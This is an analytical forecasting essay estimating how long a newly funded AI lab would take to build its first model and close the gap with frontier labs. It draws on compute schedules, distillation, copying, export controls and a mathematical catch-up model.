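Better software could therefore save four months on the same chips. More chips also shorten the run, although it is harder to keep more of them busy. The invented lab can't count on copying the leaders' largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run of late 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s if the trend of late 2025 holds. That is nine times this lab's whole cluster.

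### Reinforcement learning and testing

Chips do less useful arithmetic in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. A lab can buy more chips for reinforcement learning, but testing also needs people to look for dangerous behaviour and engineers to fix what they find. If a schedule allows only two months for reinforcement learning and testing together, six weeks of testing, as Anthropic had for Claude Mythos Preview, would leave less than three weeks for reinforcement learning.

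A first model that only matches the best model that existed when the lab was funded will probably pose fewer new dangers than Mythos Preview did, so it may need less testing. But a new lab has to set up its tests from scratch and monitor its models during training. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute a model uses to generate its output. On a fixed number of chips, this could lengthen seven weeks of reinforcement learning by more than a week.

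Grok 5 shows how long training and testing can take, even for a lab with plenty of chips. SpaceX reported around June 2026 that it was training the model on Colossus 2. In November, Musk expected it to take another two or three months to surpass Claude Opus 5.5. By his forecast, training and testing will have taken seven or eight months in total.

### The schedule in months

A first draft of the central schedule might allow six months for the team and compute, four for experiments, three for pre-training, and two for reinforcement learning with testing. The evidence from Anthropic suggests raising the last figure to three. But the lab should save about a month by starting its experiments on a small rented cluster while it waits for the main one. These corrections cancel out, so the total is still 15 months.

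| Step | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or compute, whichever takes longer | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Experiments on the main cluster | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Pre-training | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning and testing | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Build time in months** | **9** | **15** | **24** |
| First model, if funding arrives on 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The central build time is 15 months, compared with the 18 months assumed in the opening example. On 1 April 2028, the lab would be 15 months behind the frontier.

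The fast case requires an owner with a spare cluster, as SpaceX had for Anthropic. The lab would also have to test unfinished versions of the model while reinforcement learning continued, and find no serious problems. If each of the four steps had an independent one-in-five chance of going this well, the chance of all four doing so would be 1 in 625.

Delays are less independent than that, because a weak team or poor software slows every step that follows, so several steps are more likely to run late together than to run fast together. If the lab built on open land and rented nothing in the meantime, its total in the slow case would rise from 24 months to 30.

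### How a schedule fails, and the early signs

A pre-training run can fail after weeks of apparently normal progress. Before the main run, researchers do smaller runs, which Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", to predict how quickly the large model should improve. If the model falls short of that prediction in the first few weeks, the lab should stop the run and look for the fault. At the rent SpaceX charges Anthropic, the invented lab's main run would cost about $190 million a month. The lab would lose about $130 million if it found the problem after three weeks, but $570 million and three months if it found it only at the end.

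Satellite images often show that chips will come online late. Fermi, which planned an enormous data centre campus in Texas, promised one gigawatt of power by the end of 2026. By spring 2026 it had not begun its first buildings, according to satellite images from Cleanview, although its website described the first phase of construction as "already complete". SynMax found signs of possible delay at 40% of the AI data centres it watched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. The companies denied this, and OpenAI said its construction was on schedule. On 22 April 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved its estimate for the last two buildings at Abilene from July to November.

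Epoch AI assumes that a data centre needs 150 days from a finished roof to its first operation, for interior work, racks and networking. So a building that a lab plans to rent will probably be late if it has no roof five months before the promised date. Missing chillers or an unfinished substation are warnings too. The lab should also check for local opposition before it signs, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the project's sites is under way, has banned further data centres.

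Departures can delay a lab by months, and xAI had lost most of its co-founders by the time of its rebuild. The first warning may be a senior researcher who leaves just before the step they were hired to run, or a leading post that stays empty while the rest of the team grows. Backers can ask early whether at least two people could lead each step on the critical path. If only one could, that person's resignation might delay the schedule by as long as it took to hire them.

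A lab can also release a model that is already out of date, as Meta did when Llama 4 Maverick came out without reasoning. In the central schedule, the hypothetical lab settles its pre-training design at the end of September 2027, six months before release. The warning sign is that a leading lab's new model suddenly does much better on difficult tasks, for a reason the hypothetical lab's design can't reproduce.

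A new method doesn't always force a lab to start again. Reasoning depends largely on reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek could add it within months to a model it had already pre-trained. The invented lab should therefore leave its plans for reinforcement learning open until pre-training ends in December. A new method that changes pre-training would delay the lab much more, because the lab would have to repeat at least three months of work.

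### Checking the schedule against earlier labs

The quick first releases of 2023 are a poor check on the central estimate of 15 months, because those models fell well short of GPT-4. A fairer comparison is how long each lab took, counting from its own start date, to match the best model. The dated scores give only a range for when this happened, from the lab's first model to its first later model that had clearly reached the required level.

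| Lab | Months to the first general model | Months to a model that clearly matched the best one from its start date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (restart) | 9 | 9 |
| Mistral | 5 | no more than 15 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | no more than 17 |
| xAI | 8 | no more than 21 |
| Moonshot | 7 | no more than 32 |

xAI is the closest match to the invented lab. It took between 8 and 21 months, and the middle of that range is about 15, the same as the central schedule. Only Meta clearly managed it in nine months, and it already had data centres and engineers. The fast case is possible for a new company, but no new company in this group has clearly achieved it.

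The invented lab could take longer than the slow case. Of the ten labs in the earlier sample with a known start date, three had not released a general model within 24 months. Anthropic took 26 months and Reflection took 31, while Safe Superintelligence has released nothing after 30. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had to raise their money in stages. The invented lab does not, so its risk of taking longer than 24 months should be somewhat lower than three in ten. A forecaster might put it at one in four, though this is a judgement from very few cases.

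A schedule can allow for a lab's particular advantages, such as a signed lease, but its planners can't foresee every problem. Past timelines reflect the problems nobody expected, though they come from labs that had different funding and worked towards different models. When the schedule and the past timelines disagree, the forecaster should look for the step that explains the difference.

Suppose a lab's engineers promise a model in nine months, but similar labs have typically taken 15. A signed lease for a working cluster might explain three months of the six-month gap, because the lab would wait three months for its chips instead of six. If nobody can explain the other three, the forecaster should add at least half of them back, which gives ten and a half months. Planners tend to overlook delays more than shortcuts, so adding back all three, which gives 12 months, would also be reasonable.

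The schedule deserves more weight once the lab has completed some steps, because measured results can then replace assumptions. If the chips arrive in month nine instead of month six, the central estimate rises from 15 months to 18. If the lab's first large test then reaches only 15% utilisation instead of 35%, the Grok 3-sized run would take about seven months instead of three, and the estimate would rise to 22 months.

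## Allowing for copying, distillation and scarce compute

A newcomer can copy what the leaders have already worked out, so the build schedule skips some experiments. But a newcomer also has far fewer chips. The invented lab's main pre-training run would use about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI expects for the largest run of late 2027. How close the lab can get to the leaders depends on how much copying saves and how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls.

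### How knowledge reaches followers

A follower starts out knowing that an idea works, which the pioneer had to discover. The blogger sriramk compares this with the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran one in 1954, and five more runners did so in the next two years. The usual example in AI is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the release showed the approach could work at scale, so competitors could move their researchers onto it knowing that it was achievable.

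Papers and people also spread knowledge. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Researchers who change employers take their experience of training large models with them, as the founders of Anthropic and Mistral did. Public leaderboards show a lab where it is weak. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improve more in the categories where they trail their competitors.

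A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation. The term originally meant training one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use it more loosely, to mean training a model to predict a stronger model's outputs. The developer usually collects those outputs through the same paid interface as other customers.

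Some technologies are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because the technologies depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. A late starter can therefore expect to copy the leaders' methods long before it can match their supply of chips.

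### How quickly labs have copied

An early case of copying involved AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from.

Reasoning models spread faster. Several labs released their own within months of o1, including DeepSeek, which released R1 four months after it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's existing model into R1 used only about $294,000 of compute, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). That figure shows how cheaply a lab can add a known method to a good model, but it covers only one late stage of training and excludes the cost of building the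 good model.

DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The results show how much of R1's ability models of each size retained. Developers measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (science) |
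|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of R1's scores on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability distillation preserves.

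Whole companies have also caught up quickly. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert as observing that some Chinese companies started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get roughly level with the best open models. This is encouraging for a late starter, but the comparison is imprecise, and the best open models were several months behind the frontier.

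### The tenfold compute argument

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. The gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Such a lab can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. These close the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the leader with the same tenfold advantage.

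Scarce compute could make a lab more inventive. DeepSeek has developed several efficient methods, and a small lab loses less when an unusual design fails. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scale. The leading labs also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, produced transformers, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how performance rises with compute. Epoch AI therefore doubts that labs with less compute will invent faster.

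Copying spares a follower some research, but even one that understood a new model perfectly on release day would still need about three months for its own training run. In practice, followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use a large share of their compute on experiments, which suggests that copying has not spared them much of this work. The leaders can copy too. Meta, for example, reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

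Epoch AI takes distillation most seriously because it helps the follower far more than the leader. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they derive from, but they lose only narrowly in some comparisons. For example, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini about 56% of the time. Distillation also doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

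Still, distilled models often do worse outside the tested skills, and a lab that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it. Even with all three routes combined, the poorer lab probably stays behind, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models that changes this.

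### What Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro add

Three months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, close behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the view that Chinese open models advance simply by distilling American ones.

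K3 does contain an invention of Moonshot's own, a design called attention residuals. It lets a model match the performance of a standard one with 20% less training compute, but a lab would need more than ten inventions of this size, all unknown to its rivals, to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Scale probably explains more of K3's success in coming close to the leaders, which fits Epoch AI's view that compute matters most. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while Moonshot's previous models had one trillion and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task to run, three times as much as GLM-5.2 and almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

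The benchmarks may also overstate K3's capabilities. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. thezvi considers the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks its pre-training is further behind the frontier than its post-training.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence against the tenfold argument. Moonshot kept K3's size and put significantly more compute into post-training, according to ANI's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It offered the result to customers 99 days after announcing K3. K3.1 Pro beat K3 by 3.5 points in an independent test based on Japanese financial exams (*JFinBench*, 2026), although larger models generally did better across the nine open models tested. A follower with a strong pre-trained model can therefore gain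 ground without repeating pre-training, the most expensive step.

Neither model refutes the argument, because Epoch AI claimed that followers with a tenth of the compute would probably not catch up across the board, and Moonshot hasn't. A fair test would also need a reliable figure for Moonshot's compute. The Kimi models do show that a follower can stay within a few months of the frontier.

Labs with even less compute can build respectable models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, pre-trained in about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. In its developers' own tests, it was competitive with strong open-weight models. The invented lab would have 125,000 chips for its main run, though of an older and slower type. Scarce compute is a much smaller obstacle for a customer who needs a good open model rather than a frontier one.

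### How fast a known level gets cheaper

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress comes from better methods that help a lab reach a level for the first time. Catch-up progress should be faster, because followers know what is possible and can train on the outputs of existing models.

Published estimates of how fast compute requirements fall differ greatly. For models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, though another estimate is sixfold. A direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave a median of about tenfold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold. The highest estimates come from the Intelligence Index scores of models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score, the calculation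 fits a line through the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across the scores is close to 60-fold.

Critics objected that the highest figures depend on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many researchers believe that Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any efficient model released later would then make the whole field appear to have improved. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass one of the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less estimated compute, although nobody had discovered a huge saving in that week.

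Leaving out both models lowers the average from about 57 to 44 but doesn't change the median of 16, so the objection is a good reason to distrust 60 but not 16. Both figures are also uncertain because developers may have trained newer models for the tests, and because the training figures leave out the computing done when people use a model, which is a larger share for reasoning models. The rates for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so any single number is rough. A reasonable central estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

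Alibaba's own models provide a simple check. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 40-fold a year, although one pair of models from one company is weak evidence.

### What a tenth of the compute costs in months

Suppose a leader reaches some level with a very large training run, and a follower can afford a run only a tenth as large. The follower has to wait until the level costs a tenth as much:

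months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly reduction)

With a threefold reduction each year, for instance, the wait is 12 × 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 25 months. It is shorter if the follower's budget also grows. If the budget triples each year, as OpenAI's spending on compute does, the yearly reduction in the formula is multiplied by three.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Months behind, fixed budget | Months behind, budget triples each year |
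|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 13 |
| 6 times | 15 | 10 |
| 16 times | 10 | 7 |
| 60 times | 7 | 5 |

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. If Chinese labs had a tenth of the compute and a fixed budget, the compute needed to match a given model would have to fall about 52-fold a year to produce a seven-month lag. If their budget tripled each year, a 17-fold annual reduction would be enough, which is almost exactly the median estimate. The match is partly luck, because the compute gap between individual labs is not always tenfold. But it suggests that annual reductions of 3-fold and 6-fold are too low for a follower that can use everything the leaders reveal.

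A forecast that assumes required compute falls at a steady rate can't reproduce sudden drops. If o1 used ten times as much compute as R1, then DeepSeek's four-month lag corresponds to a reduction of several hundredfold a year. A single new method produced most of that reduction, and a lab can't plan when it will find the next one.

These rates already include gains from distillation, since the later models could learn from the earlier ones. A planner who uses the 16-fold figure and then subtracts more time for distillation would count those gains twice.

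The invented lab has a larger gap to cover, about twentyfold. If the leaders' runs triple in size each year, the same formula puts its first model 16 months behind at a threefold reduction, 12 at sixfold, 9 at 16-fold and 7 at 60-fold. Under the central schedule, the lab should be 15 months behind in April 2028. Its chips are therefore enough to meet that target except at the threefold rate, where they fall slightly short.

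They are not enough to make the lab competitive. To be three months behind, the lab would need a run about 38% as large as the leaders' largest at a 16-fold reduction, 58% at threefold, and 27% even at 60-fold. The lab's share is 5%, so it needs to multiply its compute during the catch-up phase or find methods that the leaders lack. The formula may be too pessimistic, since it treats compute as the only difference between labs. If Moonshot had a tenth of the leaders' compute, the formula would put it seven months behind, but K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the Progress Index when Moonshot published the model. Either Moonshot has more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, or it uses its compute unusually well, or the index understates its lag.

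### How leaders try to slow copying

A leader can prevent followers from distilling its best model by keeping it from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But such delays are not new. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, the public waited 114 days.

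Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricted releases will cause only a temporary setback, mainly for independent labs. Large technology companies can train on data from their own products. A new lab with no products would be among the worst affected.

Leaders also act against distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls on Congress to make clear that such campaigns are illegal and to help American labs share information about them. The White House has issued a memo on distillation, and a committee of the House of Representatives has approved legislation.

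People disagree about how much this would slow followers. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that outputs from frontier models are a very efficient way to start training a model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. On that view, an effective ban wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese labs. Followers can also distill from open-weight models, the best of which are now strong enough to replace Claude and GPT as teachers, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

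Thinking Machines pre-trained its first model, Inkling, independently but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. The invented lab could legally do what Thinking Machines did, but the model supplying its data would be several months behind the frontier.

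Export controls limit how much a lab can gain by copying, because it needs chips to use what it learns. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, and Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs have found ways around the controls. Prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

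Anthropic claims that closing these gaps and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with the Chinese labs, so it would benefit from both measures. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If budgets triple each year, the formula above converts an elevenfold gap into a lag of 13 months when the compute required falls threefold a year, but only seven months when it falls 16-fold. Anthropic's lower figure is plausible if the measures limit chips and also slow copying greatly. The upper figure would need a far larger compute gap.

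The controls have clearly had some effect. Executives at Chinese labs say the shortage of chips is a main constraint, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. But nobody can observe how far along Chinese labs would be without the controls, so we don't know how many months the controls add to the lag. A lab in a country with full access to American chips doesn't face this barrier, though it still has to pay for the chips and wait for them.

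### Does copying take half as long each time?

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long an open model took to match the first closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with every era. Their article also gives the average interval between the leaders' releases in each era, which is used to calculate the last column.

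| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Months | Leaders' releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 3.6 |

Followers' catch-up times have fallen, but the leaders now release models every 51 days instead of every 213, so followers are still at least as many releases behind as they were in 2024. Releases vary in size, so this count is an incomplete measure of the gap. At 15 ECI points a year, the gap has shrunk from about 11 points (8.5 months of frontier progress) to between 6 and 7.5 points (4.8 to 6 months).

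The halving also depends on the choice of models. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the original DeepSeek-R1 had already passed several score levels by January 2025 that o1-preview was the first to reach. If R1 counts as the model that matched o1-preview, catching up took a little over four months in the reasoning era and slightly longer in the agentic era. On Cloutier and colleagues' own set of benchmarks, R1 fell 12 points short, and an update in May closed the gap. They also admit they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

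Other measurements disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) uses the Intelligence Index and finds that the lag of the best open models fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. That comparison starts when the lag was at its largest, a month before R1. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the ECI and finds a slight increase instead. Kimi K3 looked like a leap, but its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, according to thezvi.

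The broader index is the better guide for a lab that wants to be close to the frontier overall, so a steady lag remains the best central assumption. Faster copying belongs in the optimistic case, and pre-training limits how fast it can get. Another halving would cut the time to between two and a half and three months, about as long as a pre-training run. A follower could match a new post-training method in that time, as Moonshot's quick upgrade of K3 suggests, but to match an advance in pre-training it would have to train a new model from scratch.

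## Calculating how long it takes to catch up with labs that keep advancing

When the hypothetical lab releases its first model, it will still be behind the leaders, who continue to improve while it works on the next one. How long it takes to catch up depends on its relative speed, the number of months of frontier progress it makes in one calendar month. Treating that speed as constant gives a quick estimate, but it is more realistic to assume that the lab slows down as it gets closer to the leaders and has less left to copy.

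### A constant relative speed

A lab with relative speed *r* gains *r* − 1 months on the leaders every month. To cut its lag from *L*₀ to *L*₁, it needs

catch-up time = (*L*₀ − *L*₁) / (*r* − 1)

If a lab's first model only matched the best model available when the lab was funded, the lab would start 15 months behind. The main example here assumes that the lab copies well and aims higher than that model, so it starts eight months behind. This is optimistic for a newcomer, since Z.ai and DeepSeek were roughly that far behind in April 2026.

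| Relative speed | Months to go from 8 behind to 3 | Months to go from 15 behind to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | never | never |
| 1.1 | 50 | 120 |
| 1.25 | 20 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 24 |
| 1.9 (Meta's restart) | 6 | 13 |

Small errors in estimating the speed matter most when it is close to 1. If a forecaster assumes 1.25 and the lab manages only 1.1, the lab will take two and a half years longer than forecast to get from eight months behind to three.

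The formula also assumes that the lab moves as fast when it is three months behind as when it was eight months behind. That is unlikely if much of its progress comes from copying.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model the speed does fall, because the follower's monthly progress is its own research *a* plus a fraction *δ* of the remaining capability gap *G*. The effect is easiest to see when the leader stops completely:

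1. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, *a* + *δG*.
2. If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader stopped, then after *t* months it is (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.
3. The gap reaches zero after ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*.

The number *u* compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its speed was *a* + *δG*₀, so the leader's lead in months was *G*₀ / (*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives

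catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

A follower that copies nothing closes a six-month lead in six months. For the same lead to take 12 months to close, the ratio must be 2, which makes *u* about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80% (3.9/4.9) of the follower's initial progress, and *δ* is ln(4.9)/12, or 0.132 a month.

The delay comes from closing the last part of the gap. At first this follower makes 0.2 months of progress per month through research and 0.8 through copying. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but it has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so after six months it is still 1.9 months behind. Closing the rest takes it another six months, mostly through its own research.

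The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time both come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for slowing American AI development by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The proposal put America's lead over China at about four to eight months and estimated that China would take roughly a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Both figures are judgements, and the group worked out its proposals in about a week. Nobody could have measured the catch-up time, because the American labs have never all stopped.

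The results change considerably within the AI Futures Project's own range of leads, if the catch-up time stays at 12 months:

| Lead when the leader stops | *u* | Initial progress from diffusion | *δ* per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 0.24 |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 0.13 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 0.07 |

Gan's full version, in which research speeds up over time, gives a *δ* of 0.106 for the six-month lead and a diffusion share of 81%.

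His assumption that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace provides a rough check. A follower whose own research runs at 20% of the leader's pace would then have only 4% of the leader's research compute. China probably has more, since the estimate that Anthropic cites would leave it with about 9% of America's compute even under tighter controls. With 9%, China's own research would run at 30% of the American pace, which would shorten the catch-up to about ten months. The AI Futures Project's figure of a year is therefore plausible, though it may be slightly too long.

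### Why a follower can keep pace without drawing level

If the leader continues at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at the resting gap *G\** = (*v* − *a*) / *δ*. On the way there, it follows

*G*(*t*) = *G\** + (*G*₀ − *G\**) e^(−*δt*)

Dividing every term by *v* measures the gap in months of frontier progress, which equal the lag as long as the leader's speed is constant. The resting lag is then (1 − *a*/*v*) / *δ*, or six months for the follower whose own research runs at 20% of the leader's pace.

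This follower's lag tends to return to six months because the follower speeds up when it has more to copy and slows down when it has less. If a good release cuts the lag to five months, for example, the follower slows down and the lag grows again. The follower can therefore release better models for years, each about as good as the leader's model from six months earlier, without ever catching up. Only faster research of its own or faster copying would reduce the lag it settles at.

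The model implies that even a lab with no research of its own would settle at a lag of 1/*δ*, or 7.6 months. That is too short, because a lab needs researchers and compute to use what it copies.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, which is consistent with this. The ECI trend lines from scaling01 for the two countries are also consistent with it, because they never cross. But individual lags ranged from 4 to 14 months, and at a *δ* of 0.132, only a follower that is still catching up can lag by 14 months.

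By other measures, followers seem to be closing in. On Arena's leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, Raman and colleagues found that the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and its margin over the fiftieth fell by 66%. If scaling01's trend lines for Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index hold, Chinese models will pass American ones in late 2027.

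Part of this convergence may come from the measures themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an argument that weaker and stronger models must converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the Intelligence Index, which stops at 100, because the leader gets near the limit first and then has little left to gain. But when scaling01 transformed the scores to remove this compression, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster bursts of progress than the American labs. He suggests that training for well-known tests, distillation or luck could explain the rest.

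A steady lag on the ECI also doesn't prove that diffusion causes the lag, because steadily falling compute requirements would keep a poorer follower a fixed number of months behind too. The two explanations give similar forecasts for a follower that carries on as before, but they differ on what would help it most.

### The invented lab's catch-up time

To get within three months of the frontier, the invented lab needs a resting lag *below* three months, since it would only approach a resting lag of exactly three without reaching it. With *δ* at 0.132 a month, a resting lag of two months requires

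*a*/*v* = 1 − 2 × 0.132 = 0.736

Its own research must therefore run at about 74% of the leaders' pace. Starting eight months behind, it is six months above its resting lag, and at three months it is one month above. The time between those two points is

ln(6/1) / 0.132 = about 13.5 months

| Months after the first model | Lag in months | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 1.53 |
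| 6 | 4.7 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 1.24 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.11 |

The lab gains two months on the leaders in its first three months but only 0.6 months between months 9 and 12. Backers who assumed it would keep catching up at its initial rate would expect it to be competitive in just over six months, less than half the time it actually takes.

Adding the 15-month build gives a lead time of about 29 months, so the lab becomes competitive in mid-May 2029. If it releases a model every three months, the month-12 model is just outside the limit and the month-15 model is within it, which moves the date to 1 July. The build schedule was also for an easier target, a first model that is 15 months behind. Starting that far behind, the lab would need about 19.5 months to catch up, for a lead time of 34 or 35 months. The extra seven months of lag add only about six months to the lead time,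 because a lab that is further behind has more to copy and so advances faster. At a constant relative speed of 1.5, they would add 14 months.

A lead time of 29 months is almost the same as xAI's 28 and much shorter than the median of 44 for earlier late starters. It is this short mainly because we assumed that the invented lab's own research would run at 74% of the leaders' pace, which by Gan's rule for compute requires 54% of their research compute. The lab's main training run would be only about 5% as large as the leaders' largest. If it also had 5% of their research compute, its own research would run at 22% of their pace, and it would settle almost six months behind them.

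To settle at exactly three months, the lab would need 60% of their pace and therefore about 36% of their compute. The calculation from falling compute requirements gave 38% at the median rate. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so the close match is partly luck, but both imply that the lab's first cluster is far too small. The lead time of 29 months applies only if the lab increases its share of compute about elevenfold by the time it releases its first model.

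### What changes the answer most

The next table shows how the catch-up time changes when one input at a time is made 10% less favourable and the others stay the same. Times are rounded to the nearest half month.

| Change | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Starting lag of 8.8 months instead of 8 | 14.5 |
| Limit of 2.7 months instead of 3 | 16.5 |
| *δ* of 0.119 instead of 0.132 | 17 |
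| Own research at 66% of the leaders' pace instead of 74% | 19 |

The lab's own research pace matters most, and catching up takes longer as that pace falls. At 65% of the leaders' pace, the lab needs almost 21 months to get within the limit, and at 60% it never does. The starting lag matters least, so a lab that can fund either a better first model or faster research afterwards should usually choose the faster research.

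A faster frontier has the same effect as slower research. When the frontier advances at its long-run rate of 14 ECI points a year, a lab working at 74% of the leaders' pace gains 10.3 points a year through its own research. If the leaders advance at the past year's rate of 20 points and the lab still gains only 10.3 through its own research, its resting lag rises to 3.7 months. This lab never becomes competitive if the leaders advance faster than about 17 points a year.

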